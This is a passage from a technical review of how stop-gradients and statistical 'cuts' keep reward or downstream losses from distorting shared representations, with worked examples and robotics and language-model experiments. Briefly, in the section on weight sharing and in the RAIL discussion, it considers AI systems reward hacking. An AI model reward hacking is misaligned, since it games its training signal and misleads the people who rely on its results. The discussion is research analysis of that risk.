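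The parallel should not be pushed too far, because the cut posterior is a proper distribution with a loss of its own. The two-stage estimate also minimises a single loss, which likewise includes a term to cancel the feedback:

J(φ, η) = U(φ) + D(φ, η) − min D(φ, η′), with the minimum taken over η′

The difference between the last two terms measures how far the head is from the best possible head for the current features. It is never negative and is zero when the head is fully trained, so J is smallest at φ̂ and η̂. The gradient of J agrees with the blocked update when the head is fully trained, but not otherwise. Calculating J would require retraining the head for every value of φ, much as an exact cut sampler has to calculate p(w|φ). The stop-gradient reaches the same solution without calculating J.

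An update that does not follow the gradient of a single loss could in principle cycle forever. *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* (Shen, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) raises this concern about stop-gradients in general. The risk is greatest when a model supplies its own training targets, because each change to the model also changes the targets. The blocked update is safer because the encoder affects the head but the head does not affect the encoder. The encoder descends U by ordinary gradient descent, and once the features stop changing, the head descends D in the same way. With small enough steps, the pair cannot cycle around a well-defined minimum.

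Updates that don't come from a single loss can still lead to the right answer. Goldstein and colleagues give a simple example in which a model learns to turn random noise into data with a standard deviation of 1.0. With a stop-gradient, training can settle only at the correct value. Without it, the updates are the gradient of a proper loss but lead to a standard deviation of 0.41.

### Other ways of limiting a reward's influence

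Developers can also protect an encoder by freezing it, scaling down the reward gradient, training separate weights on the reward, or penalising movement away from a reference model. In the table below, an adapter is a small set of extra weights added to an otherwise fixed network.

| Method | What it blocks | What it still lets through | Nearest statistical counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing the encoder | Every loss's effect on φ | The existing features, with any errors they contain | Plugging in a published estimate without access to the original data |
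| Stop-gradient with a live upstream loss | The downstream loss's gradient on φ | Further upstream learning | Two-step estimation, or a cut posterior without its uncertainty |
| Scaled gradient | A fraction 1 − λ of the downstream gradient on φ | The remaining fraction λ | Semi-modular inference |
| Separate adapter on a frozen encoder | The reward's effect on φ | Changes to the adapted features that the policy uses | Adding covariates to the outcome model |
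| Penalty for drifting from a reference model | Nothing completely | Any change that gains more than the penalty costs | Full posterior, with the upstream posterior as the prior |

Freezing an encoder resembles the situation Song and colleagues designed NeVI-Cut for, except that a frozen encoder is a single estimate instead of a file of upstream draws. A frozen encoder also cannot learn anything new that the downstream task needs. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) found this in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* when they adapted a model trained on images and text to control robots. With the original weights frozen, performance was 0%, because the model had never been trained on robot data.

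Their solution was a stop-gradient between the main model and the action expert, a separate module that produces the robot's continuous movements. The action expert's gradient cannot reach the main model, which still learns from general images and text, and from robot actions converted into word-like tokens. *FineART* (Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues, 2026) uses the same design, so its continuous-action loss has a gradient of exactly zero with respect to the main model's weights.

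Both systems learn from demonstrations rather than reward, but their stop-gradients differ from the statistical cut. Each demonstrated action appears twice, as a token in the upstream loss and as a continuous movement in the downstream loss. The stop-gradient prevents the downstream loss from changing the encoder, but the same actions still shape the encoder through the upstream loss. In a cut model, the downstream data do not influence φ by any path. A developer who wants to keep reward out of a representation therefore has to check every loss that trains it.

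Two systems that do use reward show that the effect of a stop-gradient depends on where it is placed. In *ADAPT* (2026), a navigation system for robots that work in the dark, one head chooses actions and another, the value head, predicts future reward. The value head's gradient is blocked, so errors in its predictions cannot disturb the encoder, but the gradient that trains the action head to increase reward still reaches the encoder. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, block two losses that align parts of their network with each other, but train the shared encoder with a loss that includes predicting the reward. Both designs reduce interference between losses, but neither cuts feedback from reward to the encoder.

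When several heads share features, a programmer can block the gradients from some heads and not others. *Short-to-Long* (2026) analyses a small model with several value heads, each predicting reward over a different period. It calculates how much each head's loss contributes to a change in the shared features, and how that change differs when the gradients from some heads are blocked.

Scaling the gradient is the closest match to semi-modular inference. In Carmona and Nicholls' equations, the influence parameter multiplies the downstream likelihood's gradient on φ, as λ does in the two-input example. However, *Semi-Modular Inference* estimates φ with a temporary copy of η, while a network normally has only one head. With a flat prior on η, the copy and the real parameter have the same best value for any φ, so the point estimates are the same.

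Adapters remove the conflict by adding weights, trained only on the reward, that can supply information the representation lacks. In the two-input example, let the prediction be ηh + ψ₁x₁ + ψ₂x₂, where ψ₁ and ψ₂ are the added weights. The network can then keep φ = (1, 0) and set η = 1, ψ₁ = 0 and ψ₂ = 1, which makes both errors zero. Zigler's repair for propensity scores works in the same way, by adding covariates to the outcome model. Both methods succeed only if the added terms can represent what is missing.

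An adapter protects the encoder only if the encoder stays frozen. *Action Shaping* (2026) tests this in a small network with a removable extra head. Removing the head from a frozen base raised the loss by 1.65. When the head shared trainable layers with the base, removing it raised the loss by at most 0.03, because the base had absorbed most of what the head contributed. If a reward had trained that head, deleting it afterwards would not have restored the original features.

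*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) gives an argument for sharing weights, based on a planning system with a judge, an editor and an actor that writes plans. If all three train the same encoder, almost any change to the encoder affects the judge and editor. A reward hack that leaves their work intact can then change only the weights in the actor's small head, whereas an actor with its own network could change any of its weights. The proof assumes that the judge's and editor's losses are sensitive to every direction of change in the encoder, and it covers only small changes. The argument concerns hacking more than distortion, but it suggests that separating the weights to prevent distortion could make hacking easier.

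A drift penalty is the furthest from a cut. Frazier and Nott note that using the upstream posterior as the prior for a second, downstream update gives the full posterior. A penalty on moving φ away from its upstream estimate acts as such a prior. If the penalty is as strong as the upstream data justify, it limits feedback only as much as joint training does. In the two-input example, U is the squared distance of φ from (1, 0), so training on the reward with that distance as a penalty gives φ = (0.72, 0.45), the same as joint training. A penalty ten times as strong gives the result for λ = 0.1.

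The usual penalty for language models, which compares only outputs, protects the features even less. If training doubled φ and halved η, the output ηh would stay the same and the penalty would be zero. But the feature would change from x₁ to 2x₁, and the upstream error would rise from 0 to 1.

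## Reward treated as evidence in planning as inference

In a neural network, reward changes a representation through gradients. In planning as inference, which uses Bayesian statistics to choose actions, reward serves as evidence. The planner treats success as something it has already observed, and Bayes' theorem then determines exactly how reward changes its beliefs about the world.

### Conditioning on success

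Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets out the standard version. An agent in state s takes action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s, a). These probabilities are called the dynamics. For each time step, Levine adds a variable O that equals 1 if the behaviour at that step was optimal, and ties it to the reward r:

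p(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a))

A probability cannot exceed one, so no reward can be positive. The planner can ensure this by subtracting the largest possible reward from all of them, which leaves the results unchanged. It then conditions on O = 1 at every step and infers which actions the agent took. For a trajectory, meaning a sequence of states and actions, Bayes' theorem gives

p(trajectory | O = 1) ∝ p(trajectory) × exp(total reward)

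If each action has only one possible result, conditioning can change only the actions, and the trajectory with the highest reward becomes the most probable. If chance plays a part, conditioning also changes the dynamics:

p(s′ | s, a, O = 1) ∝ p(s′ | s, a) × exp(V(s′))

Here V(s′) is the logarithm of the probability that everything from s′ onwards is optimal, so it is high for promising states. The factor exp(V(s′)) plays the same role as the feedback term p(w|φ) in the full posterior. It makes the agent plan as if good outcomes were more probable than they are.

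### A jackpot with a 1% chance

Suppose a risky action pays 10 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, while a safe action always pays 1. Both actions are equally probable beforehand. Exact conditioning scores an action by the logarithm of its average exponentiated payoff:

Risky: log(0.99 + 0.01 × e¹⁰) ≈ 5.40

Safe: log(e¹) = 1

The exponential turns a payoff of 10 into a weight of about 22,000, so the jackpot dominates the average even though it is rare. Given that the agent took the risky action and behaved optimally, the probability of the jackpot is 220.3/221.3, or about 0.995. If the dynamics instead stay at their prior values, the risky action has its true average payoff of 0.1.

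| | Risky action | Safe action |
|---|---|---|
| Score with exact conditioning | 5.40 | 1 |
| Probability of choosing it | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| Score with fixed dynamics | 0.1 | 1 |
| Probability of choosing it | 28.9% | 71.1% |

The agent earns 0.11 on average with exact conditioning and 0.74 with fixed dynamics. The result with exact conditioning also depends on the units of reward. If every payoff were a third as large, exact conditioning would favour the safe action, even though the agent would face the same choice.

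*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this optimism "an artifact of exact inference in the model, not a feature". *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku, 2024) compares the types of inference previously used for planning and concludes that they are adequate only when outcomes depend little on chance.

A similar error occurs in systems that learn to act by prediction. A Decision Transformer learns from recorded trajectories to predict the next action, given the current state and the total reward that followed. To use it, an operator asks for a high reward. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) tested this approach on a gambling task in which one action always pays 1 and the others lose money on average. The model averaged −0.02, because the recorded trajectories with high rewards include lucky gambles but not unlucky ones.

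Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, such a model can reliably achieve a goal only if conditioning on the goal does not change the dynamics. Their alternative sorts trajectories into groups that carry no information about chance events, then conditions on each group's average reward. It scored 1.0 on the gambling task and raised the score on Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent from 0.80 to 0.99.

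### Fixing the dynamics

Levine's remedy is to hold the dynamics at p(s′|s, a) and search for the policy whose trajectories are closest, in KL divergence, to those conditioned on success. This changes how the planner scores an action:

Exact conditioning: Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp(V(s′))]

Fixed dynamics: Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

A cut posterior solves a very similar problem, by a theorem of Yu and colleagues. Both methods keep the result as close as possible to the fully conditioned distribution while protecting one factor from evidence that would distort it.

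They protect different factors, however. A cut protects the first factor, the distribution of φ, and can leave the second unchanged. In planning, the protected factor comes second, because the next state depends on the action. Restoring the true dynamics while keeping the inferred action probabilities would still leave the agent choosing the risky action 98.8% of the time, since those probabilities already assume good luck. The planner has to work out the actions again. For a single decision, the solution is

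π(a) ∝ p(a | O = 1) × exp(−KL(p(s′|a), p(s′|a, O = 1)))

The divergence measures how much conditioning has changed the dynamics. It is zero for the safe action and 5.30 for the risky one, which lowers the risky action's score from 5.40 to 0.10.

Levine's method also takes the dynamics as given, but most agents have to learn them. Suppose a machine either always pays 10 or never pays, and the probability that it pays is 1% given past records z. Conditioning on the agent having played it optimally raises that probability to 99.5%, by the same arithmetic as before. Here reward distorts a belief about a lasting fact, which the agent may need for other tasks. Whether the machine pays is an upstream parameter φ, so a cut applies directly and estimates φ from z alone.

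A cut would still be a poor way to choose the action, because it infers a separate action for each value of φ, as if the agent could find out φ before acting. For example, suppose an agent can guess which way up a hidden coin lies, scoring 10 if it is right and −100 if it is wrong, or decline to guess and score 1. Whichever way the coin lies, the best action is to name that side, so an agent using the cut almost never declines. Instead, it guesses at random and is wrong half the time. If the agent averages over φ before choosing, each guess has an expected score of −45, so it declines.

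Fixing the dynamics doesn't remove every side effect of treating reward as evidence. Levine's objective adds a bonus for entropy, the randomness of the agent's choices. Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, describes an agent that can stop and collect 1, or wait for no reward and perhaps face the same choice again. If the chance of facing it again is 90%, Tolpin's equations imply that the agent stops only 22% of the time at each opportunity, because it gets another bonus each time it chooses. Dividing the rewards by a small constant, called the temperature, makes the bonus less important. Tolpin instead infers a whole policy at once, weighting each policy by the exponential of its expected reward. This agent stops 73% of the time, however likely the choice is to recur. In the jackpot example, Tolpin's method gives the same probabilities as Levine's.

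*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) objects to the variable O itself and calls the link between O's probability and the reward "peculiar and arbitrary". It proposes calculating the posterior probability that the optimal policy would visit each state and take each action there.

### Wishful thinking in decision theory

Expected utility theory keeps beliefs and desires separate. Probabilities express how likely each outcome is, utilities express how much the agent wants it, and wanting an outcome is no reason to consider it more likely. Exact conditioning on O = 1 breaks this rule by raising the probability of outcomes the agent wants.

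Economists have built models of people who break it too. In one by Leahy (2017), a person chooses beliefs that make the future look attractive, but pays a cost proportional to their KL divergence from the prior. The chosen beliefs are

p(s) ∝ prior(s) × exp(θ × desirability of s)

where a larger θ means that self-deception is cheaper. With θ = 1 this is the formula for the optimistic dynamics, and the jackpot's probability is again 99.5%. With θ = 0.5 it is 60%, and with θ = 0 it stays at 1%. The parameter θ works like the power on the downstream likelihood in semi-modular inference. Mayraz (2011), in *Priors and Desires*, describes payoffs as affecting beliefs as if they were evidence, and allows a negative parameter, which produces pessimism. Both are models of biased thinking, so they give no reason to design an agent this way.

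The rule still allows an agent to learn from rewards it has received. If the machine paid out yesterday, that is evidence about the machine. Human preference labels are also real observations, and a correct model of the raters could legitimately learn from them. The reason to block their influence is that the model of the raters may be wrong. The objection to treating O = 1 as evidence is more basic, because nobody has observed that O = 1.

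### Letting reward shape the model on purpose

Protecting a model of the world from reward has a drawback if the model is too small to represent everything. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue that limited capacity should be used for whatever affects decisions. Planners often use Bellman updates, which estimate the value of a state from the immediate reward and the predicted values of the next states. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if they produce the same updates.

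In the jackpot example, a model that predicts a guaranteed payoff of 0.1 for the risky action is simpler than the truth and value equivalent to it for a planner that maximises average payoff. Grimm and colleagues prove that training a limited model to match observed transitions can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available. In a navigation task and a game of catch, their models led to better policies in every comparison with models trained on transitions, especially when capacity was most restricted. In *Deciding What to Model*, Arumugam (2022) calls this kind of simplification "perhaps unavoidable", since real environments are likely to exceed any agent's capacity.

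The simplified model is useless for finding out how often the machine pays out. Grimm and colleagues also prove that the set of acceptable models shrinks as the number of policies and value functions grows, until only a perfect model remains. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) concludes that developers should judge a model's accuracy against a declared list of uses. That list may be long or incomplete for a representation that many tasks share, which weakens the case for using one reward to decide what to keep.

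Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, go further and train the model and the policy on one objective. The best model under this objective is optimistic by design, because it weights each trajectory's true probability by its reward. To compensate, the policy's reward includes a penalty, log(true probability / model probability), for transitions whose probability the model overstates. In a one-step version of the jackpot example, the model assigns the jackpot probability 1, so the risky action scores log 10 + log 0.01 = log 0.1, the logarithm of its true average payoff. The safe action scores higher, at log 1.

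The optimism does no harm here because the penalty still depends on the true dynamics. Eysenbach and colleagues estimate the penalty with a separate classifier trained to distinguish real transitions from the model's, so the system must still keep undistorted information about the world somewhere. In a small grid world, their agent learned faster than one with a perfect model, and reusing the optimistic model did not slow learning on dissimilar tasks. For simulated robots, they dropped the penalty from the policy's reward because it discouraged exploration, but this also removed the guarantee. One learned model predicted that a puck would slide towards the robot's arm before the arm touched it. The method still matched a strong conventional method on three locomotion tasks and beat it on four manipulation tasks.

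Training a model on value can also make it less random than the world, even with unlimited data. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* for a family of losses that includes the one behind MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. These losses compare the value of a predicted next state with the value of the real one. If the model is random, the average loss contains an extra term, the variance of the model's own predictions, which training can reduce by making the model less random.

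The jackpot example shows how large the error can be. If the model gives the jackpot a probability of q, the average squared difference between a sampled prediction and a sampled payoff is

100 × [0.99q + 0.01(1 − q)] = 1 + 98q

The loss is smallest at q = 0, so the model learns that the jackpot never happens. Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by subtracting the model's variance, which they estimate from two or more samples. The corrected loss is 1 − 2q + 100q², which is smallest at the true value, q = 0.01.

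On 1,000 small random problems, the corrected loss gave the most accurate values except when the environment was nearly deterministic. It beat both the uncorrected losses and a model trained to match the transition probabilities, which supports the argument from limited capacity. The correction also clearly improved MuZero-style training on simulated humanoid robots, but made less difference on simulated dogs. However, the humanoid agents made meaningful progress only when the researchers supplemented the value loss with a second loss, which trained the model to predict the representation of the next state.

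## Experiments on downstream training and shared representations

A stop-gradient is worth its drawbacks only if downstream training would otherwise damage the shared features. Researchers have found such damage in some networks and very little in others. Many of the experiments used labels or demonstrations instead of rewards, so they test whether gradients from different losses interfere, a broader question than whether reward distorts a representation.

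### Damage from an untrained head

The best-known evidence comes from image classifiers. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of adapting pretrained networks to new tasks. Linear probing trains only a new linear head on the frozen network's features, while full fine-tuning trains the head and the network together. Averaged over ten data sets, full fine-tuning was 2% more accurate on images like the training images, but 7% less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of image, such as sketches after training on photographs.

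They traced the loss to the head, which starts with random weights. Gradients from its early errors change the network's features, but mainly for inputs like those in the training data. The head then adapts to the changed features and no longer suits the features of other inputs, which have changed little.

Suppose a network computes the feature h = φ₁x₁ + φ₂x₂ and predicts ηh. Pretraining has set both encoder weights to 1, and the correct answer is x₁ + x₂, but x₂ is zero in every training example. Linear probing finds η = 1, which is right for all inputs. If full fine-tuning starts from η = 0 and takes small steps, φ₁ and η rise to 1.27 and 0.79, while φ₁² − η² stays at 1. Their product is then 1, so the training error is zero. But φ₂ is still 1, so the network multiplies x₂ by 0.79 instead of 1.

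Training the head first and the whole network afterwards avoids this. In the example, the head reaches 1, so no error remains to change the features. In the experiments, the two-step method was 1% more accurate than full fine-tuning on familiar images and 10% more accurate on unfamiliar ones. The damage therefore came largely from the order of training, and temporarily blocking the gradient to the features was enough to prevent it.

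### Lost information, rotated features and failed readouts

When a network gets worse at an old task, its features may have lost information or rearranged it. Either change can break a readout (a head or classifier fitted to the old features). Fitting a new readout to the changed features distinguishes the two cases, because a new readout can recover rearranged information but not lost information.

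Suppose an encoder stores x₁ and x₂ from the earlier two-input example in two separate features. An old readout uses the first feature as its estimate of x₁. The table gives the squared error of the old readout and of a newly fitted one after each change. The last row uses the single feature that joint training produced in the earlier example.

| Features after training | Old readout's error | New readout's error |
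|---|---|---|
| Both features, rotated by 30° | 0.27 | 0 |
| Both features, rotated by 30°, when x₂ is always zero | 0.02 | 0 |
| One feature, 0.72x₁ + 0.45x₂ | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The old readout does about equally badly in the top and bottom rows, although the rotated features have lost no information. It still works in the middle row, because the rotation there mixes x₁ only with a constant.

Language models can resemble the middle row. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models. Probes are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. He then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model. One was distilled, meaning it was trained on answers written by a stronger reasoning model, and the other was the developer's chat version.

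The extra training had rotated the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts by 17° to 35°, yet the old probes still worked. The probability that a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, and it did not fall more where the rotation was larger. In the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation between the two classes, more than the 82% to 86% expected from the rotation alone.

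A probe that still works may not detect what its designer intended. On a second set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful, so they were partly detecting alarming language.

### How reinforcement learning changes language models

Tsatsos left out models trained by reinforcement learning alone because the ones available had hardly changed. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's on the same prompt, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 after distillation. This finding is limited to those models. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) points out that GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, updates every weight, so a direction found before training is not guaranteed to stay the same.

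*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) directly compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning and also found smaller changes under reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a language model with three billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. For each task, both methods used the same prompts. The reward was one for success and zero otherwise, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. The researchers trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare the two methods at equal performance on the new task.

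Reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning improved the new skill but weakened old ones. Reinforcement learning also changed the model's outputs much less, measured by KL divergence from the original model. This fits the evidence from *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* that reinforcement learning preserves more of a model's internal features.

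Reinforcement learning seems to protect old skills because of the data it trains on, not because of the reward itself. It trains on responses that the model already produces with some probability, so it tends to find a solution near the starting point. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards answers from another source, which may be far from the model's own. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) likewise reports that the effects of supervised fine-tuning depend strongly on the quality, coverage and safety of the data.

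Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation by separating the effect of the answers' source from the effect of including bad answers. A simplified algorithm that trained only on the model's own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as full reinforcement learning. An algorithm that trained on both good and bad answers from outside sources caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. The source of the answers therefore mattered more than the use of bad answers.

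They also trained a small image network to tell odd digits from even ones, then checked whether it could still recognise clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so many sets of labels were equally accurate. Supervised training on the accurate set closest to the network's original outputs caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

In this small network, the KL divergence between the old and new outputs on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the change in activations explained only 52% to 55%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%. Like the results from the rotated probes, these are a reason not to treat the distance features move as a measure of damage. They also mean that reinforcement learning could cause substantial forgetting if it moved the outputs far enough. Shenfeld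 and colleagues say that the relationship between divergence and forgetting is untested in the largest models.

Some researchers have inferred stability from a model's weights instead of its features. Tsatsos cites a finding that reinforcement learning updates only about 5% to 30% of a model's parameters. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this sparsity in their own models to a number format with limited precision, which rounded many small updates to zero. When they repeated the training in a more precise format, performance was identical and the updates were no longer sparse. A count of unchanged weights is therefore poor evidence that reward did not affect part of a network.

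Du and colleagues trained a single dictionary of features on activations from the original model and all its later checkpoints, so each feature kept the same direction throughout. The largest change in a feature's average activation was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, near the output. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

To test whether the strengthened features caused the improvement, they added those features' directions to the original model's activations at layer 27, without changing any weights. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after reinforcement learning. Adding random directions did not raise this share to the same level. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less.

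A second test used a related model and 29 problems that it answered correctly only after reinforcement learning. The original model solved all of them at least once in 64 attempts. But another 2,000 steps of training raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% when format was ignored, so the small early changes may not reliably predict the effects of longer training.

Features for objects and units grew weaker in this experiment, but a feature can be less active on average and still carry its information. Fitting new readouts for the objects and units before and after training would show whether the model had lost this information or only rearranged it.

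Preference labels can also move features during reward model training. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained reward models on labels from a weaker model and compared their features with the original ones layer by layer. The features moved most in the middle and final layers. The paper also tested a method it calls anchoring, which restrains movement away from the original model. Very strong anchoring kept the features closest to the original but could restrict learning too much. Anchoring a hundred times weaker gave the best results and still reduced the movement. This resembles the offset example, where partial feedback could do better than either a full posterior or a cut.

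### Insulating a robot's main model

The most extensive experiments with a stop-gradient come from robotics. Driess and colleagues call their method knowledge insulation. The language part of their main model has about two billion parameters. The action expert, which produces the robot's movements, adds 300 million randomly initialized parameters. They apply the stop-gradient inside the attention layers, where the action expert uses the main model's features.

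The fairest test of the gradient block compares the insulated model with an otherwise identical version that lets the gradient through, which the researchers call joint training. In one task, a robot had to open a kitchen drawer in an unfamiliar room, put the requested objects inside and close it. The insulated model did much better than joint training, which had trouble following the instructions. In a second task, clearing a table, joint training also performed well when the training data came from one type of robot, but it completed less of the task than the insulated model when the data came from many types.

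Mixing general image and text data into the training often made the stop-gradient less important. Letting the gradient through harmed the robot's ability to follow instructions when such data were absent, but a jointly trained robot could also follow them well when the data were included. A strong upstream loss can therefore repair some of the damage that a stop-gradient prevents. The general data were also useful in their own right, particularly for handling objects that the robot had not seen in training.

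The researchers blame the action expert's random starting weights, much as Kumar and colleagues blamed the untrained head. One comparison supports this explanation. A design that used the main model's own weights to produce continuous actions, with only small new input and output layers, followed instructions better than π₀, an earlier model with a new action expert and no block.

Other results provide less evidence about the effect of the block itself. π₀ needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to reach a similar level on the table task, but the insulated model learned about as fast as a model trained only on action tokens, so the token loss probably accounts for most of the speedup. On a set of tabletop tasks, the insulated model scored 0.55 ± 0.09 and π₀ scored 0.49 ± 0.09. The other real-world comparisons each used ten attempts per task and model, too few to detect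 small differences.

The frozen main model had 0% success, so Driess and colleagues call the stop-gradient sensible "if and only if" the main model also learns to predict actions through its own loss, here the token loss. A developer who blocked reward from training the shared features would likewise need to train them on some trusted source for whatever they would have learned from the reward.

Other groups have since adopted the method. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of robot models, describes it as a refinement that applies to several ways of producing actions. *LabVLA* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a robot model for laboratory work and reports that the features became less reliable without it. That model succeeded in 71.1% of attempts, compared with 63.3% for π₀, but the two also differ in training data and size.

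The experiments are good evidence that a new module's gradients can interfere with a pretrained model, but all these systems learned to imitate demonstrations, so the results provide no evidence about training with reward. The experiments also measured the robots' behaviour, which doesn't show whether a robot that ignores an instruction has lost the relevant features or just stopped using them.

### Keeping reward out of a shared encoder

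Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, provide a much closer test. They study a common way of training robots, in which a teacher with extra information learns from reward and a student with ordinary sensors then copies it. The teacher may learn a strategy that depends on things the student cannot see. In Corners, one of their simulated tasks, an agent has to reach one of four corners. The teacher can see which corner is the target, but the student has to search for it.

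RAIL gives the teacher and student a shared representation. One encoder processes the teacher's observations and another the student's, and training makes their outputs similar when both come from the same situation. The encoders therefore tend to keep what both agents can see and discard the rest. A single policy learns from reward using the teacher's features, and the student later runs the same policy on its own features. A stop-gradient prevents the reward from changing either encoder.

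The researchers also trained a version without the stop-gradient. The table gives success rates for three tasks and total reward for QuarterCheetah, a simulated control task.

| Task | Teacher, blocked | Student, blocked | Teacher, unblocked | Student, unblocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| TunnelVision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| CollectHealth | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
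| QuarterCheetah | 2,628 | 2,510 | 2,283 | 1,899 |

In the first two tasks, the reward gradient barely affected the teacher but ruined the representation for the student. The reward was sound and the teacher earned it as intended, so the result resembles the constructed example of the nurse and the kidney estimates, in which training distorts a shared representation without any reward hacking. In the other two tasks, the unblocked teacher also did worse.

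The researchers think the reward pushed the encoder to include the teacher's private information. They tested the blocked encoder in Corners by training a new network to read its features. The new network identified the target corner only 25.4% of the time, about the same as guessing, but recovered the agent's position perfectly. The evidence about the unblocked encoder is less direct because it comes from the gap between teacher and student.

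In Corners, leaked information is a more likely explanation for that gap than the reward gradient pushing the two encoders' outputs out of alignment. When the researchers kept the block but removed the loss that aligns the features most closely, the student's success fell to 0.66 in TunnelVision but only to 0.98 in Corners. The unblocked student's success rate of 0.28 in Corners is also close to the one in four expected of an agent that heads for a corner without knowing the target.

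For the first three tasks, Mammadov and colleagues also froze the encoders and trained a new policy on a second version of the task. In Corners, for example, the goal moved from the corners to the sides of the grid. Only the teacher took part in this training. The resulting policies worked for the student without further training and did at least as well as students trained directly on the new reward. The blocked representation was therefore useful for more than one task, though only within the same environment.

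Despite the block, reward still influenced the encoders through two indirect routes. Reward had shaped the policy, which determined the situations the encoders trained on. One encoder loss also discouraged changes in the policy's outputs, so its gradient passed through weights that reward had trained. A statistical cut would close both routes. The results suggest that closing only the most direct route can be enough when a strong upstream loss specifies what the representation should contain.

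### Actors, critics and moving features

Reinforcement learning systems often contain an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward. Sharing a network between them saves computation. In *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, Kachaev, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2025) compared three arrangements in simulated movement tasks: separate networks for the actor and critic, a shared network that both trained, and a shared network that only the actor trained.

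When both losses trained the shared network, performance collapsed. The gradients grew to extreme values in the task where the researchers tracked them. Blocking the critic's gradient prevented this, and the system performed about as well as one with separate networks. The researchers conclude that the two losses pull the features in conflicting directions.

This experiment involves reward but does not test whether to keep reward out of a representation, because the actor's gradient, which increases predicted reward, still trained the shared features. Only the gradient from reward prediction was blocked. The result is evidence about cuts of the same kind as the robot models provide, since it shows that two losses can interfere.

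A frozen encoder can also protect the reward from changes in the policy. In *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chu (2026) trained a small network to adjust a reward model's scores using features of the prompt and the response. Chu took these features from a frozen copy of the original language model and, for comparison, from the model being trained.

Over 1,000 training steps, the variance of the adjustment was 0.002 with the frozen features and 0.087 with the changing ones, a 43-fold difference. On an instruction-following test, the final model won 90.8% of comparisons with the frozen features, 87.1% with the changing ones, and 84.3% after the same training without any adjustment. The small network was less reliable when the features had changed since it was fitted, but it still helped.

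The frozen copy kept the reward measure steady, but it did not protect the policy's own features, which the reward continued to change.

### Evidence for letting the gradient through

In some systems, such as the one in *JEPA Policy*, a downstream gradient improves the shared features. Hung, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning*, report results suggesting that a gradient from reward can do the same, although they did not set out to test the effect of blocking it.

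In one study, researchers started robots' vision encoders from several kinds of pretraining and then trained the robots by reinforcement learning. In the EXPO algorithm, only the critic's loss trains the encoder. Encoders pretrained on imitation, video-frame order or general images gave little or no improvement over an untrained one. In PPO, the actor's loss also trains the encoder, and every pretrained encoder had a higher average success rate (89.6% to 96.8%) than the untrained one (86.4%).

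Hung and colleagues suggest, as "one possible reason", that the actor could directly use features that predict good actions. They did not block the actor's gradient to test this, and the two algorithms differ in many other ways. Much of the average gain came from one of the three tasks, fitting a square nut onto a peg. The untrained encoder's success rate on that task was 64.2%, with a standard error of 16.5 points over three runs. In a task with a soda can, the encoder pretrained on general images did worse than the untrained one.

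The evidence about pretraining is stronger. Their own method trains the encoder to predict future reward, and a second loss trains it to rate demonstrated actions above others. Of the four encoders compared, this one produced features with the most information about an object's angle relative to the robot's gripper. A linear readout of its features explained 81% of the variance in that angle, compared with 60% for general image features, 50% for imitation and 45% for an untrained encoder.

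A critic trained only to predict reward can largely ignore the camera, because in successful demonstrations the position of the robot's arm already shows how far the task has progressed. The researchers checked this by replacing one input at a time with the same input from another moment. In one critic trained without the second loss, replacing the arm's position moved the prediction 90% of the way to its value at the other moment, while replacing the image moved it only 9%. With the second loss, the figures were 35% for the arm's position and 53% for the image.

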